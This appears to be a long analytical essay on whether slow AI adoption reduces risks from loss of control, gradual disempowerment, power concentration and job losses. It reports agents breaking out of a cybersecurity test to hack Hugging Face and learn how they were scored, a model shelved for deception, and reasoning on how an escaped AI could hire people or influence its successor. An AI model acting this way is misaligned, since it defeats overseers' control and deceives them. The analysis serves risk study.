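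If Reed is even partly right, slow adoption also reduces the risk from internal deployment. If it lowered that risk from 5% to 3% in the earlier example, and the risk from wide adoption stayed at 2%, the total risk would be 4.9% rather than 6.9%.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI also reported that, on 19 July, agents used one another's work to get into the company's research computers.

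The attack harmed another company before any customer had adopted the technology, so slow procurement in hospitals and banks could not have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a form of deployment, and that ordinary security measures might have contained them. But OpenAI would have had to put those measures in place, because none of the barriers to wide adoption blocked the agents.

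The break-in is weaker evidence that AI can permanently escape human control. The test involved hacking, the agents' aim seems to have been narrow, and people found out what had happened. The break-in shows how agents can evade the limits their developers set, but not that these agents could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down.

### What shelving a release leaves open

Two months later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

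Shelving the release protected customers, but OpenAI would have had to restrict its own staff's use of the model separately. AI companies also use models before they release them. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher rose sharply in late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that the company later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Delaying a model's public release could even increase its use inside the company by freeing chips for research. Fewer people would rely on the model, but some of them might be using it to write the training code for its successor. A rule about who may use a new model inside the company could therefore affect the risk of loss of control more than the model's public release date does.

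A proposal on Willison's blog would reverse the usual order by having the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could have access to it. This would avoid giving the leader a growing advantage, but it might not stop the frontier from advancing, since a rival could use the model to build a better one.

### Whether an uncontrolled AI would need factories

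An AI that people could no longer correct would still depend on electricity, chips and repairs, but it wouldn't need its own robots as long as people provided them. Staff who thought the AI was behaving normally would keep its data centre running, and power companies would keep selling electricity.

An AI could also pay people to do things it couldn't do itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that powerful people hire others for their intelligence, and that an AI could hire people and other AIs. An AI can't open a bank account in its own name, but it could work through a person who can. Someone who received instructions and payments over the internet might never learn that an AI had sent them.

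Escaping from the company could be expensive, though. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each copy needs eight H100 chips, and that renting each chip costs $2 an hour. Running one copy for a year would cost about $140,000, and running 1,000 copies would cost $140 million, which would be hard to earn or steal without anyone noticing. The company pays for computing in its own data centre, so a misaligned AI might gain more by staying there and influencing the next model than by escaping.

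An AI that escaped its company's control would still depend on people, which would limit what it could do. If people discovered the loss of control and agreed on what to do, they could cut the power. The AI also couldn't survive without people until it had robots to do their work.

Slow adoption also makes it easier to shut down an AI. Shutting down one that only does research for a single company costs that company money, but officials may hesitate to shut down one that also runs hospitals and payment systems, even when they know something is wrong.

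### How barriers can hide the danger

The same slow adoption could leave governments without a warning. Suppose an AI able to take over its developer's research will exist in 2029, and a government takes the danger seriously only once AI has eliminated 5% of office jobs. If employers adopt AI quickly and those job losses come in 2027, the government has two years to prepare, but if slow adoption delays them until 2034, it starts preparing five years after the AI exists.

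This is a good reason not to use employment or GDP as warning signs, but a weak reason to want faster adoption. Faster adoption would increase the risk from wide deployment, and a government alarmed by unemployment might respond with worker retraining rather than better security at AI companies.

People can also get warnings from events that don't change GDP, such as the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra considers METR's assessment of Anthropic an even bigger update about AI risk than the break-in, and it too came from inside a company.

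Warnings of this kind depend on what companies let outsiders see. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with data on unreleased models. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the same data quite well.

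Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The company has proposed publishing how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. A government could get warning from those figures years before it would from a change in unemployment, provided other companies published the same kinds of figures and an independent party checked them.

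### Whether delay leaves time for safety research

A delay in wide adoption gives researchers more time to make AI safe before most people depend on it. They can learn from early failures, improve their tests and find better ways to supervise AI agents. This argument is the strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and the AI Futures Project partly agrees with it. The project expects control measures such as monitoring to work while AI is close to human level, and in its scenario even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better.

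Slow adoption by customers doesn't delay a danger that begins inside an AI company. Safety researchers gain time to address it only if something slows the company's own progress, such as a shortage of chips, a need to learn from customers or a deliberate pause.

AI might speed up safety research as well. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's AI agents beat the company's own baselines on a small-scale safety problem. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that making AI safe takes three years of research and then one year in which people review the results and agree on what to do. A dangerous AI is five years of research away. AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, but not the review:

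| Speed of research | Safety work finishes after | Dangerous AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 years | 5 years |
| Twice as fast | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Three times as fast | 2 years | 1.7 years |

At today's pace, people are ready a year early. At three times the pace, they are about four months late, even though AI has helped safety research as much as other research, because review still takes a year. That review is an institutional barrier, and in this case it slows only the people trying to prevent the harm.

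Clark describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In the example, holding research to twice today's pace instead of three times would give safety work just enough time to finish.

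## Gradual loss of human influence, concentrated power and social conflict

An AI company could lose control of a model while hospitals, banks and law firms were still deciding whether to buy it. Other harms can't begin until AI is widely used, so barriers to its spread affect them much more. One such harm is gradual disempowerment, the slow decline of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their functions.

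### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they need people to function. People can vote, strike or boycott a company, but being needed also gives them influence. This influence is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far. A government that needs healthy soldiers and educated taxpayers has a reason to pay for hospitals and schools even if it never holds an election.

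In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to workers. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because they have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what most people want.

Governments might change in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources rather than from their citizens' taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and its citizens take less part in politics.

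Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. A cult that ruins its members eventually runs out of members, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but decide very little. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Either could result from each firm and ministry choosing the cheaper or faster option, without any AI plotting against people.

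Attempts to help can also backfire. If AI takes over most paid work, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue.

Oil states are imperfect evidence for this. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found any. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. So laws and habits can keep protecting people whose work the state doesn't need. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers and officials, so it can't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

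### Which steps barriers can stop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. Barriers slow some steps toward that outcome much more than others.

| Step | What slows it | Does slowing prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace most of their workers | Reorganisation, checking of output, a shortage of robots | No, it postpones it, because firms that switch can undercut those that don't |
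| Governments live mainly on taxes from AI businesses | The time it takes for wages to shrink | No, it postpones it |
| AI produces and selects most of what people read and watch | Very little, since anyone can open an app | No, and the delay is short |
| AI does the work of officials, judges and police | Procurement, security clearance, laws that require a human | Yes, for as long as those laws last and people obey them |
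| People lose the means of taking control back | Elections, courts, strikes | Possibly, if people act while they still have leverage |

On the slow adoption curve, AI's share of work would take about 16 years to rise from 10% to 80%, compared with a little over three years on the fast curve. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues' growth model, workers receive 45% of income in 2030, so governments would need workers' taxes for some time.

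Kulveit and colleagues cite a much more alarming estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, and he placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. But his account requires enough automated industry to sustain an economy without people, and physical barriers could easily delay that until after 2040.

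Extra years help only if people use them to make rules that will still hold when people have less leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important work. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't.

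This seems right about exporters and armies, which compete directly with foreign rivals, but it is less convincing about courts. A country that requires human judges doesn't lose its cases to countries with faster courts, and it can afford the judges' salaries. Such limits could last as long as voters wanted them.

Human checks can also weaken while the rule requiring them stays in place. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI, and people then lose the ability to challenge it. An official who has to approve 500 AI decisions a day may satisfy a rule that requires human review, but she doesn't have time to examine each decision carefully. In armed forces, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military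 AI Risks* (2026), the decline may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority.

People could lose influence without losing their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams that combine people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but let the AI shape their decisions in ways that don't reflect human values, employment figures would look healthy while human influence fell.

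### Small harms that add up

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that still function but no longer need people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is more concerned that institutions will stop functioning. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

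Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it almost impossible for people to agree on facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

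Slowing the damage can sometimes prevent such a collapse. Suppose a society can absorb 20 units of damage before it becomes this fragile. If AI does three units of damage a year and institutions repair one, it reaches that point in ten years. If slower adoption halves the damage to 1.5 units a year, it takes 40 years. If the damage stays below one unit a year, the society never reaches that point. But adoption that is merely slow eventually reaches the same level, and the damage rises to three units a year. Unless institutions can repair three units a year by then, slow adoption only postpones the collapse.

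Barriers also slow some parts of Kasirzadeh's scenario much more than others. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to reorganise, whereas a few capable criminals could carry out the cyberattack. Slow adoption therefore does more to keep society resilient than to prevent the attack.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread across the world, but not that the damage would be irreversible, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

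### Whether people would resist

Both accounts describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include only feedback that makes the risk worse. Job losses might lead to more automation, for example, but they might also lead to strikes, new laws and governments elected to stop it. He also expects any loss of influence to differ between countries, because the European Union's social protections may soften the effect of job losses and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

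Jedlička is right that conflict is largely missing, but "only" is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider attempts to resist, such as redistribution and regulation, and argue that these may fail or create new dependence. They say much less about what angry people would do.

Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rural protesters destroyed threshing machines. He also argues that printing helped spread Reformation ideas and probably contributed to the wars that followed. People are already resisting AI through hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' demands for protection in 2023. Skilled professionals who lose their work to AI may organise better than farm labourers did.

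These cases show that people often fight back when machines threaten their living. They are much weaker evidence that fighting back works, since the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Jedlička calls the analogies "mainly heuristic", which seems fair. They are a good reason to include resistance in a risk model, but he chose examples that involved conflict, so they can't be used to estimate how likely it is. That would require counting the inventions that people accepted quietly as well.

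The past may also be too reassuring. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, because the societies that avoided disaster may simply have been lucky. Earlier protesters also had leverage that future ones may lack. Mill owners could do without hand weavers, but they still needed people to run the new machines, and a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early. Slow diffusion may help most against gradual disempowerment by lengthening the period in which refusing to cooperate still works.

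### Upheaval before the technology arrives

Jedlička also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs in five years can strike, riot or elect a new government now. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in which the response to an expected technology becomes strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI.

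Diffusion barriers do little to delay this, because news about AI spreads faster than AI itself. Slow adoption could even prolong people's fear by years, although it also gives them time to discover that some of their fears were exaggerated.

The idea is hard to test because it allows for so many outcomes. Jedlička thinks such an upheaval could stop advanced AI or fail to stop it, and that if governments suppress the upheaval, it could strengthen the people already in power. He also considers its timing very hard to predict. The theory is therefore useful for adding possible outcomes to a scenario, but not for estimating when they would happen.

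### When only a few can use the best AI

Slow diffusion reduces harms that depend on wide use of AI, but it can also help a few companies or states gain power over everyone else. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, while a parliament or court may take years to adopt one.

METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, an institution using 18-month-old models is five doublings behind, so its AI can handle tasks only about 1/32 as long as the newest models can. A regulator that far behind would struggle to check what an institution with the newest models was doing, though the gap in task length doesn't make that institution 32 times as powerful.

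*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests how a temporary lead could become permanent. Those ahead could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape national and international rules in their own favour. Physical barriers can also widen the gap between countries, as China's shortage of advanced chips shows.

Competition limits this danger. AI companies make money by selling access to their models, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the public is only months behind the leaders. But access isn't enough if an institution can't reorganise to use it. A court that subscribes to the latest model but still relies on a ten-year-old filing system remains far behind. Governments that want to prevent concentrated power should therefore speed up adoption in the bodies that check the leaders, or slow the leaders down, because a rule that delays everyone by a year doesn't narrow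 the gap.

Governments can also lose power to a company without anyone intending it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a government might come to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations, which would give political power to whoever controls the AI.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Seizing power has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and police have to arrest protesters. Even a dictator can't mistreat the army too badly, because it might overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Kulveit and colleagues count this dependence on people as one of the main things that keep governments tied to human values.

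Suppose a coup needs 20 military units, and each has a 10% chance of refusing to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of the units and always obeys, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real soldiers watch what others do, so refusals tend to come in waves, and a coup can succeed without every unit. But replacing a unit with AI still removes people who might have refused or revealed the plan.

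Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. However, all copies of a model are likely to make the same decision, and whoever controls the training could remove this behavior from every copy at once.

Procurement, security clearance and laws requiring human command all slow the replacement of soldiers, but a ruler who wants loyal machines may be able to waive them. The physical barrier is weaker than for automating the whole economy, because suppressing protests in a capital city might take only thousands of drones, which factories could already supply. A cautious ruler still has reason to hesitate, because a successful cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of its weapons.

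Rulers have often protected themselves against coups by dividing armed power among rival forces. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) considers how to do the same with AI. The division works only if no single group can block every route by which civilians could regain control. Suppose a government could regain control through the army, the police or the courts. If all three depend on one company's computers, that company could block them all, whereas three separate suppliers would have to conspire to do so. But three systems cost more than one and take longer to buy, so a government in a hurry is likely to give up this protection.

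### When everyone relies on the same model

Shared systems are dangerous even when nobody wants to seize power. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes "diffusion effects", which arise when many AI systems are in wide use and interact. Developers can't predict these effects by testing one model. One example is a monoculture, in which many institutions use the same model, so a subtle flaw in it appears in all of them. Another is a cascade, in which AI agents in financial markets or other connected systems react to one another and a small error grows into a large one.

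Suppose each of ten banks uses a lending model with a 5% chance of a ruinous flaw. The chance that all ten banks fail together is 5% if they share one model, but about one in ten trillion if their models are independent. The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both cases, but a country can rescue one bank much more easily than ten. Different companies often train their models on similar data, so the chance that banks with separate models all fail together lies between these two figures.

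Slow adoption helps here because it gives people time to find a flaw before most institutions depend on the flawed system. If 1% of hospitals use a flawed model and the flaw takes three years to find, about 2% will be using the model by then on the slow adoption curve, compared with about 21% on the fast one. The slower spread prevents harm rather than postponing it, provided that hospitals using the model report the flaw and other hospitals heed the reports.

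Barriers can also create a monoculture. If approval is so expensive that only two companies can afford it, every hospital will use one of two models. Regulators could reduce this risk by making approval cheaper for small suppliers, or by limiting how many critical institutions can depend on one model.

### Who pays for slow adoption at work

Slower adoption gives workers time to retrain or move, which matters a great deal if they struggle to find jobs in unfamiliar fields, as they do in Korinek and colleagues' model. But it protects people who already have jobs more than people looking for their first. Suppose an office employs 100 people and ten leave every year. If AI lets it cut five jobs a year, it can hire five people instead of ten and sack nobody. In the first year, employment falls by 5% but hiring falls by half.

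American payroll data fit this pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide job losses from AI by June 2026. But since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. This gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

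The gap is largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist workers, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

The Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, which makes a general slump in hiring a less convincing explanation for the American gap. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

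The evidence from France is less clear. The French Treasury considers the overall effect on jobs still uncertain because firms' use of AI is recent and modest (*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026). It finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, two of the most exposed industries. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

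Employers may also be cutting back because of what they expect AI to do. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms will invest less in the skills of people they expect machines to replace soon. A law firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 will have fewer experienced lawyers in 2036, and may then have to rely on AI even if the lawyers it could have trained would have been better.

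## How barriers weaken and how they harden

Barriers to AI can weaken by accident, as may happen when a law firm stops hiring trainees and becomes dependent on AI. People also weaken barriers on purpose by ignoring rules, working around them or persuading governments to drop them. Meanwhile, voters, officials and people who live near data centres are creating new barriers. Anyone who builds a 20-year adoption lag into a risk model therefore has to decide whether the lag will still be 20 years once AI is much better.

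### Doctors and lawyers who don't wait for permission

The AI Futures Project extends its argument about bold adopters from AI companies to individual professionals. A hospital that wanted an AI tool for predicting sepsis used to need long meetings, a contract worth millions of dollars, IT specialists to connect the tool to its records, and training for its doctors. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan can type the plan in. The project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Workers often use AI this way against company policy.

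Fitting the logistic curve to the lawyers' figures gives about 19 months for the spread from 10% to 90%. That is less than half as long as on the fast curve, but law firms didn't reorganise in 19 months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that access to a tool is not diffusion, which depends on how long people use it and for what. The 76% is also hard to reconcile with the 12% of doctors who told the American Medical Association that they used a chatbot for second opinions, though the two surveys may have asked different doctors about different uses.

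A doctor who consults a chatbot without approval still sees the same number of patients in the same appointments. Getting more out of AI requires changes to the rota, the records system and people's jobs, but a manager can't plan around a tool that staff aren't supposed to have. Informal use therefore does little to bring forward mass unemployment, which requires employers to reorganise.

Unofficial use of AI can make other harms happen sooner. If doctors use a chatbot that their hospital hasn't officially adopted, the hospital doesn't test it, record its mistakes or notice that half the doctors are asking the same model. Patients lose the protection of a formal review, and the hospital still waits years for most of the benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device rules to prevent widespread reckless use. But liability mostly takes effect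 after something has gone wrong, as when some lawyers had to admit that an AI had invented the cases they cited.

A bold user in a powerful job may also have a large effect after spending very little time with AI. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, people noticed that the rates matched what four popular AI models recommended when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied using AI, and the AI Futures Project treats the story only as plausible. If it were true, one conversation with AI would have affected world trade, and it would not have shown up in any survey of working hours.

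### What a brilliant new colleague still can't do

Patel objected to the prediction of slow diffusion on the grounds that a capable enough AI could join a firm more easily than a new employee could. The AI Futures Project thinks this is already beginning. Because language models are general and in some ways resemble people, a lawyer can consult one much as she would a paralegal, with no special software.

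But even a brilliant new employee doesn't start with the authority to sign the accounts, dismiss a manager or change a patient's treatment. Organisations grant such powers gradually, and partly on the condition that they can take them back and hold somebody responsible. Skill is one reason to trust a colleague with more authority, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for her mistakes.

In the accountant example, employers took 15 years to buy an AI and reorganise around it. Suppose they spent 12 of those years learning what the AI could do and redesigning the work, and three deciding who could approve accounts without a human check. An AI that learned each firm's habits by itself might cut the 12 years to one. The other three years would remain, so the job losses would move from 2044 to 2033. Self-integration would remove most of the delay in this case, but much less in a hospital where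 most of the delay comes from deciding who has authority.

Owners of private companies can also hand over authority to AI quickly. A founder with no employees can let an AI run her advertising and pay her suppliers tomorrow, as long as she accepts any losses. Handing over authority is harder in government and in licensed professions, where the law specifies who must decide.

In a joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. The *AI 2027* team would consider handing over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the AI was safe. How long this barrier lasts therefore depends partly on people's choices, so forecasters can't predict it from the AI's abilities alone.

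### Races that loosen the rules

A government that fears losing to another country has a reason to waive rules that slow its own companies. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China create special economic zones where companies can build a robot economy without the usual red tape.

A much milder version happened in May 2026. The White House had drafted an executive order asking AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), President Trump pulled the draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The order he signed 12 days later kept the review but cut the maximum period of access, and so the potential delay to release, from 90 days to 30.

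Special zones would probably work better for factories than for most other things. A factory can move to wherever the rules are loosest, but a hospital has to be near its patients, and a court can't leave its jurisdiction. If rules explained the whole difference between Chinese and Western building times, factories in an American zone would open at least 15 months sooner, but their owners would still have to wait for gears, machine tools and chips.

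Politicians may also resist the pressure to race. Leicht doubts that an American president would ignore calls for regulation once cheap AI workers had arrived, as the president does in *AI 2027*. The Trump administration has promised to protect jobs, and if it did nothing, state governments or its opponents in the 2028 election could win votes by acting instead. This argument is more convincing for unemployment than for weapons, because voters know when they have lost their jobs but may not know when a government has exempted a secret military project from its own rules.

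Rivalry also leads countries to add rules. A country that loosens controls on its own companies may tighten them on other countries, as the United States did when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

### Using AI to win exemptions

AI could help people remove the barriers that delay it. A company could use it to find gaps in a regulation, draft an application for a waiver or prepare a separate argument for every member of a committee. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies that have superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Leicht thinks AI could instead help institutions manage the change well enough to prevent much of the upheaval, but that this would be hard and could take a while.

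Writing the documents is often a small part of the delay. Suppose an agency receives 40 applications a month and can decide 40. If AI makes applications so easy to write that the agency receives 100 a month, and it still decides only 40, then after a year 720 are waiting, which is 18 months of work. The average applicant waits longer, even though the application took less time to prepare. The agency could use AI to speed up its reviews, provided it can get the software through its own procurement process. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem in legal services, where both sides use AI to do more work against each other and society gains little.

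Influence also depends on who is asking. In May, officials cancelled a ceremony for the original executive order hours before it was due to begin. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reports that calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders prompted the cancellation. A stranger could have used an AI to write what they said, but wouldn't have had the same access to the White House.

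Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, while the AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best human persuaders should be the limit. But lobbyists often try to make an exemption serve the official's interests, for example by promising a factory in her district. AI could be very good at finding such bargains even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion.

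### Why better AI can make human bottlenecks matter more

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that human bottlenecks matter more as AI becomes more productive. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, for example, the number of new drugs depends on how fast the FDA can approve them.

Suppose companies submit 20 good drugs a year and the regulator can review 25, so the regulator isn't holding anything up. If AI raises submissions to 200 good drugs a year, approvals rise only to 25, and 175 good drugs join the queue every year. The barrier hasn't changed, but it now delays most of the additional drugs.

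Cowen makes a similar point with the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the weakest performer sets the quality of the whole. If an AI does its part of a job correctly 99% of the time and a person does the rest correctly 80% of the time, the whole job comes out right about 79% of the time. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time raises this only to about 80%. Much of the extra intelligence is wasted as long as people remain involved.

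The same arithmetic gives people a stronger reason to remove the bottleneck. Before AI, a faster drug regulator would have approved no more drugs, but now it could approve up to 175 more a year. A company whose AI is right 99.9% of the time will also ask why it still needs the person. Cowen accepts that AI doesn't have to work with people on some specialised calculations, and some AI research may be of this kind.

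Whether pressure to weaken a barrier succeeds depends partly on who notices the harm the barrier causes. Patients harmed by a drug can blame the regulator that approved it, but patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug may never learn that it existed. In an emergency everybody notices the harm from delay, and in 2020 American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

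Cowen also expects slow adopters such as government, education and health care to make up more of the economy as other things get cheaper. Suppose half of spending goes to industries with a four-year adoption lag and half to industries with a 20-year lag, so the average lag is 12 years. If the fast industries' share falls to 20%, the average rises to almost 17 years, even though no industry has become slower.

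Cowen wrote this in February 2025 and guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth. He expected AI to spread faster than electricity, which he said took up to 40 years. His argument doesn't rest on doubts about the technology, so technical progress since then doesn't refute it.

### Backlash that grows with speed

In Cowen's account the barriers can stay as they are, but Leicht thinks faster AI progress strengthens the barriers that slow it down. He therefore calls AI progress "homeostatic", by analogy with a body that sweats more as it heats up.

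Some friction arises inside AI companies, which have to hire lawyers, salespeople and support staff to serve a rapidly growing number of customers. Leicht worries that this could ruin the culture that produced their research, but he thinks the public reaction to AI matters more. He compares the mechanisation of weaving, which came suddenly and led to violent uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for people to move to cities and find other work. If AI takes over jobs, art and personal conversation within a few years, he expects fear and protest that politicians will be keen to exploit.

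Resistance does not always slow a technology for long, as the Luddites found. People react to what they can see, so an AI company that kept its best models to itself could avoid much of the backlash. Leicht answers that investors won't pay for ever larger data centres without proof that AI is useful, so companies have to release products. But a company can sell last year's model while it uses the newest one for research.

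Leicht was also sceptical that AI-assisted research would greatly speed up AI development, and said that people who disagreed might not find his model persuasive. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research has since weakened that part of his case.

Data centres give the backlash a physical target. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) observes that Americans increasingly express their growing distrust of AI as anger at these sites. Residents may object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills, and a county can refuse planning permission.

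A company that one county turns away can try another, so scattered opposition delays it much less than widespread opposition. If each county takes six months to decide and the company applies to one at a time, it waits an average of one year for permission when half of all counties refuse, and five years when nine in ten do. The company could shorten the wait by applying to several counties at once or by building abroad.

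Unlike a hospital's caution, this barrier limits the computing power available to AI companies themselves, so enough local opposition could slow AI research as well as adoption. The effect would come late, though, since companies already have the chips and buildings they will use for the next year or two.

### Washington's control over model releases

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 described the government's review of new models as voluntary, and stated that nothing in the section on reviews authorised a mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the government wanted to stop foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic withdrew both to comply.

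The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a wider release on 8 July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that no single step created a licence, but that after what happened to Anthropic, other companies had good reason to treat a request as an order. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

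"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of that summer, but the delays were short. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's wider release came 12 days after its limited one. An adoption lag of years would hardly change if every new model arrived two or three weeks late.

The barrier could become much larger because so little constrains the officials who run it. They finalised the review framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework. In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Officials who can hold a model for 18 days without publishing their criteria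 might hold the next one for six months, or let a favoured company's model through immediately.

Tillipman describes how a voluntary review can harden without any new law. An agency might first give companies that take part a small advantage when they bid for contracts. Once most bidders do, the agency can require participation. Contractors then demand the same of their own suppliers, including AI companies that have never dealt with the government. FedRAMP, the security authorisation for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later became law. Companies can slow this process. Industry pressure narrowed a similar cybersecurity scheme for defence contractors and delayed it for years.

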